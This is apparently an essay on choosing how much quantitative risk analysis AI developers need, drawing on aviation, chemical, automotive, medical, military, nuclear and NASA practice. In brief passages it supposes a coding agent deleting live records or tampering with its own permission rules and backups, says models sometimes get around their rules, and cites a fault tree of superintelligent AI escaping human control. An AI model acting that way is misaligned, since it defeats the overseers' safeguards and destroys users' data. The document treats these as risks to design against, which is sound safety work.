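Waiting can have irreversible effects of its own. The OECD gives the example of climate change, where governments that postpone controls avoid spending money they could not recover but allow warming they cannot undo. Similarly, a developer that postpones a safeguard cannot reverse an attack that happens in the meantime.

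There is little evidence on how large quasi-option values are in practice. According to the OECD, a 2002 analysis of forests in Costa Rica found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but that uncertainty mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. If AI is similar, a developer should estimate the main losses properly before refining its estimate of the value of waiting.

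### Six levels of detail

There are usually options between a verbal assessment and a full quantitative model. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) distinguished six levels of treating uncertainty and asked when the most thorough, which can be complex and costly, is justified. The table gives, for each level, a decision that can be settled with that much analysis.

| Level | What the analyst provides | A decision it can settle |
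|---|---|---|
| 0 | A list of hazards and ways the system could fail | Whether to take a precaution that costs almost nothing |
| 1 | The worst possible loss | Whether to go ahead when the developer could absorb even that loss |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound on the risk | Whether the risk is small enough to ignore |
| 3 | A best estimate of the probability and the loss | Which option has the lowest expected loss, if the options differ clearly |
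| 4 | A curve showing the probability of each level of loss | Whether the chance of a very large loss is within a stated limit |
| 5 | A family of such curves, showing how uncertain the estimates are | Whether to pay for more research, or what to do when experts disagree |

An analyst can stop at the first level of analysis that settles the decision. Level 0 is enough for the coding agent's untested backups, and the decision about the $5 million safeguard needs little more. A developer confident that the chance of danger is at least 2% can buy the safeguard without working out whether the chance is 5% or 20%.

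Level 1 is of little use for the most capable models, since someone can nearly always describe a worse case, up to human extinction. Level 2 is good for dismissing small risks but unreliable for ranking large ones, because a cautious analyst's upper bound on a minor risk may exceed a less cautious analyst's upper bound on a serious one.

Level 5 separates two kinds of uncertainty that a single curve combines: chance, such as which companies criminals happen to attack next year, and ignorance, such as whether the model can help them at all. Research can reduce ignorance but not chance, so an analyst has to separate the two to judge whether more research is worthwhile. In the safeguard example, separating them took only one number, the 10% probability that the model is dangerous. A decision with many uncertain inputs may need the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

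Analysts need to know what the choices are before they start. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) recommends that regulators identify their possible actions first, to help them plan which uncertainties to assess. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) emphasises how uncertainty could affect the comparison between a plant's estimated risk and the limit that applies to the decision. For example, the limit might be 1 in 10,000 and the estimate uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. A more precise estimate could then change the decision if the current estimate is 1 in 20,000, but not if it is 1 in a million.

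Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, suggests that analysts of global catastrophic risks (GCR), which are risks to civilisation as a whole, begin with a broad, shallow model that covers many risks and gives only rough ranges. They would then calculate which uncertainties most affect the choice between precautions, and add detail on those. An AI developer could do the same with its list of misuse scenarios instead of modelling the most familiar one in depth.

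### Choosing the starting probability

These calculations need a probability before the study begins, even though the purpose of the study is to find that probability. Barrett and Baum propose starting from expert judgement and updating it as data arrive. Without expert judgement, an analyst can treat all possibilities as equally likely, but they warn that the answer then depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. With two categories, "harmless" and "dangerous", the probability of danger is 50%. Splitting "dangerous" into "moderately dangerous" and "extremely dangerous" raises it to 67% without any new evidence.

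Expert judgements also differ. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth* reports forecasts from an earlier tournament of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, and 3% among specialists. If two executives disagreed by that much about the model in the safeguard example, the study would be worth nothing to the executive who estimated 0.38% and $5.2 million to the one who estimated 3%.

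The objection is weaker than it looks, because the developer does not need an exact starting probability. Neither executive would buy the $20 million safeguard without more information, so they disagree only about whether to pay for the study. If they consider both estimates equally plausible, they can start from the average, 1.7%, which makes the study worth $1.2 million. If everyone's estimate were between 20% and 60%, they could agree to buy the safeguard and skip the study while still disagreeing about the probability. The calculation is least helpful when plausible estimates fall on both sides of a boundary between decisions and the study costs about as much as it might be worth.

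### Catastrophic losses

Very large losses are a more serious problem for this method. Barrett and Baum cite published values for preventing human extinction that range from $600 trillion to infinity. If the dangerous model could cause a $600 trillion loss, and the $20 million safeguard still prevented four-fifths of it, the safeguard would be worth buying at any probability above about 1 in 24 million. No test of an AI model can show that the chance of a catastrophe is below that, so no realistic study would change the decision. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability justifies any expense, so the method gives no basis for choosing between precautions.

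Even when a loss is finite, its average in dollars can understate the risk if the loss would bankrupt the company. Economists account for this with utility, a scale on which a ruinous loss counts for more than its amount in dollars. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two measures of what information is worth to such a company: the increase in expected utility, and the most the company should pay for the information. The value of studying one catastrophe also depends partly on what people are doing about others, because the value of preventing it does. An article from the American Economic Association explains that if society removed the threat of catastrophic climate change, it should then be willing to pay somewhat less for a defence against asteroids.

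Barrett avoids putting a price on catastrophe by measuring how much each precaution reduces its probability per dollar. Research is worth buying as long as the whole package, research included, reduces the probability by at least as much per dollar as the best precaution available without it. In simplified form,

$$\text{value of research} = c_{\text{before}} \times \frac{\Delta p_{\text{after}}}{\Delta p_{\text{before}}} - c_{\text{after}}$$

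where $c$ is the cost of the best precaution, $\Delta p$ is the reduction in the annual probability of catastrophe, and "before" and "after" refer to the research. Suppose the best known safeguard costs $100 million and lowers the probability by 2 in 10,000. If research is expected to find one that costs the same and lowers it by 3 in 10,000, the research is worth up to $50 million. Nobody has had to say what a catastrophe would cost.

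Barrett's example compares a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion food stockpile for all of humanity. When the analysis includes nuclear war, the stockpile has an 80% chance of being more cost-effective, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. When it excludes nuclear war, deflection has a 99.9% chance of being more cost-effective, but perfect information is still worth $400 million. The inputs are only illustrative, but the comparison shows that the scope of an analysis can determine both which precaution looks best and how much it is worth spending on more information.

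Barrett's method assumes an unlimited budget, but an organisation with $10 billion gains nothing from learning that it should spend $1.8 trillion. The formula can also assign a positive value to research that doesn't change which precaution is best, which is hard to justify unless the research changes how much of that precaution people buy. Developers can rank precautions by cost-effectiveness, but somebody still has to set a risk tolerance to determine when the remaining risk is low enough to release a model.

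### Losses that fall on other people

The safeguard example treats all the damage as the developer's own loss, but in practice the victims bear most of the cost of an attack. Suppose the developer pays only a tenth, through lawsuits and lost business. Its expected loss is then $5 million without the safeguard and $21 million with it, so it has a financial reason to go without. Even after a warning from the study, the chance of danger would be 31%, well below the 50% at which the safeguard would pay for itself. The study wouldn't change the developer's decision, so it would be worth nothing to the developer, though it is worth $6.8 million when everyone's losses count.

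A developer can therefore calculate correctly that it needs neither the study nor the safeguard, yet leave the public with an expected loss of $45 million instead of $9 million. An outsider who reads that "further analysis would not change the decision" should ask whose losses the calculation included.

Howard addressed this problem for physical risks in a 1980 paper in the same collection. He argued that nobody may impose a large risk of death on others without their consent. A court could forbid an activity that exceeded a set limit unless the person responsible had insurance to pay for the harm. Insurance would also correct the developer's incentive in the safeguard example. If insurers charged $50 million to cover the model without the safeguard and $10 million with it, the developer would face the full losses and have a reason to pay for the study. But insurers would need a reasonable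 estimate of the risk to set those premiums, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

### Analysis that serves more than one decision

A study that cannot change the developer's choice may still change someone else's. At a 60% chance of danger, the developer should buy the safeguard whatever the study finds, but the result might affect whether a regulator requires the safeguard for every company or what premium an insurer sets. An analyst can include these decisions when calculating the study's value, but will probably miss some, so the calculated value may be too low.

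Numbers also make it easier to hold a developer to account. If a developer records a 10% chance of danger and its reasons, outsiders can challenge the figure, compare it with those of other companies, and check over many such forecasts whether the developer is usually too optimistic, whereas they can do much less with the word "low". This is a good reason to require a written estimate even when the choice is obvious, though a rough one may be enough. The case for requiring an expensive model is weaker, since a company could also commission one to defend a decision it has already made.

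Some benefits of analysis do not depend on numbers. Barrett and Baum note that the most useful results of a probabilistic analysis are often the insights and better communication that come from building it. Their 2017 paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, presents a fault tree of the ways a superintelligent AI could escape human control and cause a disaster. They left out the probabilities because many were highly uncertain and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. The tree still identifies events to watch for and places where a precaution could interrupt the path to disaster.

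## How other engineering fields stage their analyses

Engineers often draw a fault tree before they can estimate its probabilities. Companies that build aircraft, chemical plants, cars and medical devices all start with a qualitative list of hazards. Their standards specify which hazards need quantitative analysis, based mostly on how severe the harm would be, how unfamiliar the design is, and whether a simpler analysis has already settled the decision.

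### Aircraft, from concept to certificate

ARP4761A, a guideline from the engineering association SAE International, describes the usual stages of analysis for aircraft. While an aircraft is still a concept, engineers carry out a *functional hazard assessment*, in which they ask what would happen if each function, such as braking on the runway, failed or operated at the wrong moment. They can do this before anyone has designed the brakes. A crew that knows the brakes have failed can divert to a longer runway, so the engineers may rate a failure as less severe if the crew is warned of it.

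Once engineers have a proposed design, a *preliminary system safety assessment* divides the permitted probability of each serious failure among the parts. Suppose the limit for losing all braking on a one-hour flight is 1 in 10 million, and two independent systems would both have to fail. Each system can then have a failure probability of about 1 in 3,000. The final *system safety assessment* uses test results and the failure rates of real parts to check whether the finished design meets the limits.

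The numbers therefore begin as requirements, which need no data, and become estimates only when there is something to measure. An AI developer could likewise decide during planning that a filter must stop 99% of dangerous requests, then find out during pre-release testing whether it does.

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains to manufacturers of large aircraft how much analysis each failure needs. Manufacturers may propose other methods.

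| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Usual analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | Review of the design and installation |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | Review of the design and installation |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | Qualitative, with failure-rate data for some complex systems |
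| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | Qualitative and quantitative |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Qualitative and quantitative |

The analysis required depends on more than the severity of a failure. If a system is simple and conventional, engineering judgement may be enough even for a catastrophic failure. The same is true of a complex system if the manufacturer can show that it closely resembles an approved one, which usually requires access to all the design data for the earlier system. A calculation alone generally can't show that a catastrophic failure is improbable enough, because the inputs are too uncertain. The FAA took much the same position in 1982 in the first version of this guidance, which said that the search for failures should be qualitative and that the estimate of their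 probability could be qualitative or quantitative.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how much the first rating affects the later analysis. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", partly because it assumed that pilots would react within seconds. A higher rating would have required a more detailed failure analysis. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Congress later told the FAA to emphasise the documentation of failure modes and pilots' response times, which it did in the 2024 revision.

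An early qualitative rating can do as much damage as a wrong quantitative estimate, because it determines which hazards get no further analysis. The FAA advises manufacturers to update the functional hazard assessment as the design develops. An AI developer has even more reason to do so, since a model can acquire new abilities during training while its design stays the same.

### Where one in a billion came from

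The limit for catastrophic failures dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde. The FAA recounts their reasoning. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly 10% of them resulted from the design of aircraft systems. The regulators wanted Concorde's systems to do no worse, which gave a limit of 1 in 10 million per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up the probabilities of every such failure was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 of them and gave each an equal share:

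$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

An aircraft with 1,000 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would exceed the combined limit tenfold. The limit for each failure is therefore based on a rough accident rate and a guess about how many ways an aircraft can fail. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have had an acceptable safety record. That record cannot show how much the limit contributed, since manufacturers never used it alone.

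The most important of the other rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The FAA counts any group of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If one faulty sensor would mislead two computers, their errors therefore count as a single failure. Applied to AI, this rule would disqualify a safeguard in which one copy of a language model checks another's work, unless the developer could show that the two copies do not make the same mistakes.

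Another rule concerns hidden faults, such as when the backup job in the coding agent example stopped running in March and nobody noticed. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such faults where practical or make them easy to detect. One accepted way to limit the remaining faults is to keep the product of the failure rate and the time between checks below 1 in 1,000. If the backup job stops about once every four years and the company checks it every three months, the product is $0.25 \times 0.25$, or about 1 in 16. A daily check reduces it to about 1 in 1,500. The company could make this change without estimating how often the agent will delete something.

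The FAA also leaves some risks out of its probability calculations. It considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to errors by pilots or mechanics, so manufacturers have to show that the warnings are recognisable and the tasks reasonable. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the probability limits because too many factors can lead to an evacuation, and requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Its definition of external events omits sabotage and other deliberate acts. The one-in-a-billion limit is therefore a poor precedent for a numerical limit on AI misuse, which starts with someone's intention to cause harm.

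When a system is new and has no failure data, the FAA advises building extra caution into the analysis or the design. This precaution applies from the first flight, and experience in service can later justify relaxing it, for example by lengthening the time between inspections.

### Chemical plants and offshore platforms

Process engineers also start before the design is complete, with a workshop to list the main hazards of a proposed plant. Once detailed drawings exist, they carry out a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP). A team goes through the drawings one section at a time and combines words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure. "Reverse flow" might lead the team to realise that a chemical could run back into a tank and react violently.

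For the serious scenarios, engineers may then use *layer-of-protection analysis*, a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a level gauge sticks once in ten years and the tank starts to overfill. The operator misses the alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic valve fails to close 1 time in 100. The tank overflows with a frequency of

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.0001 \text{ per year}$$

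or once in 10,000 years. If the company's limit is once in 100,000 years, it needs another layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10. The layers must be independent. If the gauge that sticks also controls the alarm and the valve, neither will work, and the tank will overflow once in ten years.

A full *quantitative risk assessment* (QRA) adds computer models of fires, explosions and gas clouds, and estimates the risk to people across the whole site. Australia's offshore safety regulator, NOPSEMA, recommends a tiered approach in which companies screen every hazard with simple methods and examine those with high risk or high uncertainty in more detail. NOPSEMA's *Risk assessment* (2020) describes QRA as more rigorous than the alternatives and better for choosing between safeguards, but slower and more expensive. A complex facility does not automatically need a QRA. The regulator worries that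 companies may put more effort into applying these methods than into preventing accidents.

That worry has a precedent in Britain. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people. A public inquiry found that nobody had properly assessed the platform's major hazards, and new regulations required operators to submit safety cases that included QRA. Official guidance set a maximum frequency for damage to a platform's temporary refuge, where workers shelter in an emergency, and operators could estimate that frequency only with QRA.

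The results disappointed the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience*, a personal account by Ian Whewell, a former director of HSE's offshore division, describes how consultants wrote long numerical analyses that had little connection with conditions on the platforms. Two experts could start with the same data and reach different conclusions, so a company could get the answer it wanted. Once a company had an overall figure in the "acceptable" range, it used the figure to argue against further safeguards, which held back the improvements the regulations were supposed to encourage.

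HSE dropped the specific requirement for QRA in 2005. In its new guidance, it told companies to start with a qualitative assessment and move to semi-quantitative and then fully quantitative methods only where necessary. HSE still listed that guidance on its website in 2026. Whewell says the industry welcomed the change, and that QRA remains useful for comparing options but is weak as an absolute measure of risk.

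This is one regulator's recollection, without accident figures from before and after the change, but the incentive it describes is easy to recognise. British law requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, so they must keep looking for worthwhile improvements even when the risk is already tolerable. A company that can point to a single risk figure below a limit has an excuse to stop looking. AI developers could have the same excuse if a regulator set a numerical limit without also requiring them to consider further safeguards.

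Britain's experience also does not rule out all early calculations. Offshore engineers sometimes make a rapid, approximate QRA when choosing between basic designs, because moving the living quarters away from the gas equipment is easy during design but nearly impossible once the platform is installed. This estimate only has to show which layout is safer. The calculations that HSE objected to came later and were meant to show that a particular platform was safe enough.

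### Cars and medical devices

Car manufacturers follow ISO 26262, a safety standard for electrical and electronic systems. At the concept stage, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often drivers are in a situation where it would matter) and controllability (whether drivers could avoid the harm). If a fault turns the steering sharply at motorway speed, the event gets the top rating on all three scales, because it could be fatal, motorway driving is common and few drivers could recover. This puts it at the most demanding safety level, D. Lowering any one rating by a step would reduce the level to C.

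None of this requires a failure rate. Engineers start using failure rates when they design the hardware. For level D, the standard's target for random hardware faults is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. A million cars each driven for 300 hours a year would cover 300 million hours, so they would meet the target with fewer than three such failures a year. Engineers can check a design against this target because suppliers know roughly how often each kind of chip, resistor and connector fails.

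Makers of medical devices lack data more often. Their risk management standard, ISO 14971, requires them to estimate the probability and severity of harm from the information available. If they cannot estimate the probability, they must list the possible consequences and use that list to decide which safeguards they need. A stricter rule in the related software standard, IEC 62304, requires manufacturers to decide how carefully to develop a program on the assumption that it will fail.

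The manufacturer of a pump that delivers a drug into a patient's vein, for example, assumes that the software will at some point order ten times the correct dose, then asks what would happen. If a separate mechanical limiter would stop the flow, the manufacturer can put the software in a less demanding class. If nothing would stop it, the manufacturer has to develop the software more rigorously or add a limiter. Under this rule, not knowing the failure rate makes the requirements stricter and gives the manufacturer no reason to wait.

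### Rating autonomy instead of probability

American military projects use MIL-STD-882, which covers a system from design to disposal. The Department of Defense published the current version, Revision E, as *System Safety* in 2012, but AcqNotes, a guide to defence purchasing, dates the latest edition to September 2023. According to 2024 slides from a conference of the NDIA, a defence industry association, reviewers had found 62 gaps in the standard and were considering a Revision F.

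For most hazards, the standard uses a matrix of severity and probability. For software, it replaces probability with how much control the software has, because past data cannot show how likely a newly written function is to fail. Software that can fire a weapon before anyone has time to intervene gets the most thorough analysis and testing, while software that only displays information that an operator can check against other sources gets less.

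This scheme suits AI agents better than most of the others because a developer knows during planning how much control it intends to give them. An agent that runs its own commands on a live database would get a more demanding rating than one that suggests commands to an employee, and the company could assign both ratings before testing either agent. But actual control can drift from the description. An employee who approves every command in two seconds exercises very little control, so the company would have to check the rating during operation.

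A rating also has to lead to specific work. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) notes that the military standard gives little detail on which measures each level of risk requires, and suggests borrowing them from the car standard.

### Why software standards avoid failure rates

DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, specifies the work in more detail than MIL-STD-882 does. Its five levels correspond to the FAA's five severities. Software that could contribute to a catastrophe is at level A, where developers have to meet 71 objectives. Level D has 26 objectives and level E has none. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the decision's outcome by itself.

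The standard says that a level does not imply a failure rate, so an analyst cannot enter "level A" in a fault tree as a failure rate of one in a billion. A calculation showing that a flight control system meets the FAA's limit therefore mainly covers hardware faults. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, similarly sets numerical targets for safety functions, which engineers check with hardware failure rates. For software, it recommends development techniques that get stricter as the required level rises.

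The division exists because hardware and software fail differently. Valves wear out at different times, so an engineer can watch 10,000 of them and calculate a failure rate. A program does not wear out, but any mistake in it is in every copy, and each copy fails whenever it receives the input that triggers the mistake. The failure rate then depends on how often that input occurs, which may change with a new airport or customer. Testing cannot confirm the extremely low failure rates that a flight control system needs, as Butler and Finelli calculated. Standards bodies therefore regulate what they can inspect, such as requirements, reviews and tests.

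The FAA calls this approach development assurance and accepts it where a system has too many possible states to test them all. Its weakness is that nobody has shown how much each objective reduces the failure rate. The evidence is mainly that aircraft with software developed in this way have rarely crashed because of a programming error. (The software on the 737 MAX did what its specification said, and the specification was the problem.)

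Learned systems lack many of the properties that development assurance relies on. On a conventional program, a reviewer can trace the requirement "warn the crew if the cabin loses pressure" to the lines of code that implement it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can point to the ones that implement a refusal. The code that runs the model is a fairly short sequence of arithmetic operations, and most of them run for every input. A few test questions might therefore run almost every statement, which would satisfy the coverage requirement at level C but reveal almost nothing about what the model will do.

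AI developers can still match the amount of scrutiny to the potential harm, use independent review, and keep careful records of data and model versions. But they have more reason than aircraft manufacturers to measure failure rates, because they can run a chatbot through a million conversations and their other evidence is weaker. A million conversations would be far too few to verify a limit of one in a billion, but enough to tell whether a filter misses one dangerous request in 100 or one in 10,000.

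Some learned systems are also easier to analyze for safety than their internal complexity suggests. The FAA cites equipment that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can bring down an aircraft. The software may be complicated, but the equipment can fail in only a few ways that matter to the crew: it can give a false alert or misleading information, or stop predicting. A neural network that did the same job would have the same few failures to list. A general-purpose language model has no single job, so its developer cannot write such a list.

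### Fixed requirements and probabilities together

Touzet and colleagues compared how five sectors model risk and found that all five used both *deterministic* and *probabilistic* analysis. Deterministic analysis requires a system to survive specified accidents regardless of their probability, while probabilistic analysis estimates the likelihood and harm of a wide range of accidents.

| Sector | Fixed requirement or test | Use of probabilities |
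|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand specified accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe | Estimates of how often thousands of accident sequences would occur |
| Aviation | An aircraft must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | A matrix of severity and probability for operational hazards |
| Cybersecurity | Scores for the severity of known software flaws | Simulations of annual losses in money, especially for insurance |
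| Finance | Banks must remain sound in a hypothetical severe recession | Limits on the probability of large losses |
| US Navy submarines | Verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Selected studies of new technology |

The balance between qualitative and quantitative assessment varies greatly between fields. Finance depends mostly on probabilities and uses stress tests to supplement them, because a bank's daily loss limit excludes the worst days. A bank with a 95% limit of $1 million expects to lose no more than that on 19 days out of 20, but the limit does not measure how much it could lose on the remaining day. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, does not accept probabilistic assessments as grounds for certification because inspectors cannot verify them.

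Engineers working on submarines have estimated the probability of fires in new lithium-ion batteries without historical evidence, although the usual advice is to wait for data before quantifying. They could do this because they used the estimates to improve the design, while certification still depended on evidence that an inspector could check. An AI developer could likewise use speculative estimates to choose between safeguards without offering them as proof that a model is safe.

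Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well than the other sectors, because a severity score for a software flaw is used to set priorities, and calculating one does not by itself satisfy any safety requirement. In civil aviation, aircraft designers have used numerical limits since Concorde. Touzet and colleagues describe the sector as moving from fixed rules to a probabilistic approach between the late 1990s and the 2010s, which is a fair description of how airlines and manufacturers came to manage safety as organisations, but not of aircraft design.

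*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and reaches a compatible result. In all four sectors, governments commonly decide what level of risk is acceptable and companies have to show that they meet it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, checks food against numerical limits on pesticide residues and also prescribes how manufacturers must produce it. The paper also finds that several industries got risk limits late, often after a disaster. The United States introduced safety procedures for federally owned dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

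Touzet and colleagues conclude from their five sectors that AI needs fixed requirements too. For the most serious risks, they argue that the probability must be zero and that developers should have to prove it. The sectors they studied do not support requiring zero probability, because their fixed requirements guarantee only that a system can cope with certain accidents and leave some risk from all the others. For example, an aircraft that can survive any single failure may still crash after two, which is why the FAA also limits the probability of combinations of failures.

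### What AI has in common with these fields

Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic analysis is hard to apply to AI. The method needs a stable list of credible accidents, and a general-purpose model can behave in too many ways for anyone to compile one. Models sometimes find ways around the rules they are given. Developers also cannot safely stage a real loss of control to test their safeguards. These problems all stem from a model's lack of separate components that can be tested one by one.

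Aircraft manufacturers have decades of failure data on pumps and valves, and their designs change slowly. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA requires at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. If the manufacturer replaces one pump, most of that analysis still holds. If an AI developer gives a model another month of reinforcement learning, any of its behaviour might change, and the developer has no equivalent of a wiring diagram to show which earlier conclusions still hold. A detailed risk model of an AI system may therefore become outdated much sooner than one of an aircraft, although the parts that describe attackers and victims could stay valid for longer.

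The similarities are greatest for the equipment around the model. Access controls, backups and shut-off switches are conventional engineering, with known ways of failing and failure rates that a company can measure. A developer can assume that the model will misbehave, following the rule for medical software, and then use layer-of-protection analysis to calculate whether the other layers would contain the harm.

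Take the coding agent again. The company does not know how often the agent will try to delete live records, so it assumes once a week, or about 50 times a year, which is far more than it expects. It adds a permission rule that blocks such commands and tests the rule with 3,000 commands like those the agent might issue. If none gets through, the rule probably fails less than 1 time in 1,000. It also improves its backups until restoration fails only 1 time in 20. The expected number of permanent losses is then at most about

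$$50 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 = 0.0025 \text{ per year}$$

or one in 400 years. Even if the agent misbehaved ten times as often as the company assumed, the figure would be one in 40 years. The company has a usable number without ever having estimated the reliability of the AI.

The calculation depends on the agent being unable to tamper with the safeguards. If the agent has a password that lets it change the permission rule and erase the backups, both layers could fail together, just as the alarm and the valve did when they shared a gauge. To prevent this, the company needs a fixed requirement, such as storing the backups under an account the agent can never use. It can impose this requirement before it has any data.

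The method also requires that the harm happen where the developer can put a barrier. A company can restore a deleted database, but if somebody learns from a model how to make a pathogen, the remaining steps take place in a laboratory the developer has no access to, so the developer has no later layer of its own to add to the calculation.

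## What spaceflight and nuclear power learned about risk numbers

Engineers can't launch 3,000 Moon rockets to measure how often crews die, the way a company can test a permission rule 3,000 times. Spaceflight and nuclear engineers therefore had to estimate risk by combining the failure rates of parts. NASA tried this in the 1960s, disliked the results and largely gave it up for twenty years. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a similar analysis of reactors in 1975, partly disowned it in 1979, and later made such analyses a normal part of licensing.

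### Apollo's alarming estimate

When the Apollo programme began, NASA accepted that probabilities could help it choose between mission designs. But *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle* (Paté-Cornell and Dillon, 2001) reports that the estimates were so pessimistic that the agency turned away from the method. The exact figure is hard to establish. *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* (Jones) gives the estimated chance of success as "less than 5 percent" and reports that NASA's administrator felt the numbers "could do irreparable harm". Jones takes both from an earlier account, and a NASA guide to probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) introduces the story with "Legend has it". The accounts agree that the estimate was very low and that NASA then stopped making such estimates.

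The reason for the error is clearer. Analysts entered a cautious failure rate for each subsystem instead of their best estimate. Suppose a spacecraft has 100 subsystems, all of which must work, and each fails once in 1,000 missions. The mission succeeds with probability $0.999^{100}$, or 90%. If the engineers responsible for each subsystem cautiously write down 3 failures in 100, the calculated chance of success is $0.97^{100}$, or 4.8%, which is too far from the true figure to be useful.

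NASA later attempted seven Moon landings and succeeded in six. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least six successes would have been about one in ten million, so an estimate that low was plainly wrong. But Apollo's record did not show that the risk was small, because nine crewed flights to the Moon without a death give a 95% upper bound of 28% on the chance of a fatal accident per flight. Jones argues that the programme's success still seemed to justify the decision to stop calculating risk.

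NASA relied instead on FMEA and a Critical Items List of parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle. These methods identify weak points but do not show how much each adds to the risk. A critical part that almost never fails may matter less than two backups that tend to fail together. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that NASA staff still often quoted failure probabilities of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million per flight without much justification. The agency had given up the analysis that could have tested those figures.

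### The Shuttle before Challenger

In the early 1980s, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Space Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 270 years and expected to lose one.

NASA had evidence against the lower figure. It needed a risk analysis because the Shuttle was due to launch Galileo, a space probe that carried plutonium. Analysts found that solid-fuel boosters had failed on about 1 launch in 40. By Jones's account, NASA set this record aside and "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. An internal analysis at its Johnson Space Center used 1 in 100,000. The US Air Force objected that the first study's risk levels had "no quantitative justification at all". The analysts had found the right weak point, since a booster failure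 later destroyed Challenger.

The shuttle's first 24 flights were safe, but this could not settle the disagreement, because the chance of such a run was 79% on the engineers' estimate and almost 100% on the managers'. In January 1986, Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The accident was evidence for the engineers' estimate, which put the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights at 22%, almost 900 times the managers' 0.025%.

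NASA could have learned this from earlier flights, before the fatal accident. The physicist Richard Feynman pointed out in an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that if the risk was much higher than 1 in 100,000, flights would show troubles and near failures. Several earlier flights had shown such trouble, when hot gas eroded the O-rings, the seals in the boosters' joints. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite a later analysis by Kaplan, which found that the near-misses before Challenger could have indicated a much higher failure probability.

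In a made-up example, if a quarter of flights came back with damaged seals, and tests suggested that 1 damaged seal in 25 would burn through, the risk would be 1 in 100 per flight. A couple of dozen flights are enough for a rough estimate of how often seals are damaged, but estimating how often damaged seals burn through still takes tests or judgement.

A demand for numbers also did harm the night before the launch. Engineers warned that the O-rings might not seal in the cold, but they could not prove that the launch was unsafe. Jones notes that the formal process required quantitative data, not engineering concerns, to cancel a launch. This put the burden of proof on the people who saw the danger. A developer that accepts only measured failure rates as a reason to delay a model would put the same burden on its own worried staff.

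### What the later Shuttle estimates found

After Challenger, NASA reviewed its failure analyses, and the Critical Items List grew from 2,369 items to 4,686. The agency could not afford to redesign them all, and the list did not show where to begin. A review panel recommended quantitative methods for setting priorities. Without an estimate, NASA could not tell which part of the vehicle to strengthen, though some people at the agency replied that the money would be better spent on the strengthening itself.

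Two pilot studies showed NASA that a few items on the list accounted for most of the Shuttle's risk, and that earlier analyses had overlooked several important ways it could fail. The study of the auxiliary power units found that an extra backup unit could also make the vehicle more dangerous, because each unit might leak hydrazine and start a fire.

The table shows how estimates for the whole vehicle changed.

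| Estimate | Chance of losing vehicle and crew, per flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| NASA engineers, before Challenger | About 1 in 100 |
| Study for the Galileo launch, ascent only | 1 in 78 (median) |
| First attempt at a comprehensive PRA, 1995 | 1 in 76 to 1 in 230 |
| Limited PRA, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA's rough estimate, 2005 | About 1 in 100 |
| Actual record, 1981–2011 | 2 in 135, or 1 in 68 |

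NASA made its last estimate after a second accident, when Columbia broke up in 2003 on its way back to Earth. Broad (2005) reported that the new figure was more than twice NASA's estimate from before the accident. Even so, every estimate after Challenger was within a factor of four of the actual record, while the managers' estimate had been off by a factor of more than 1,000.

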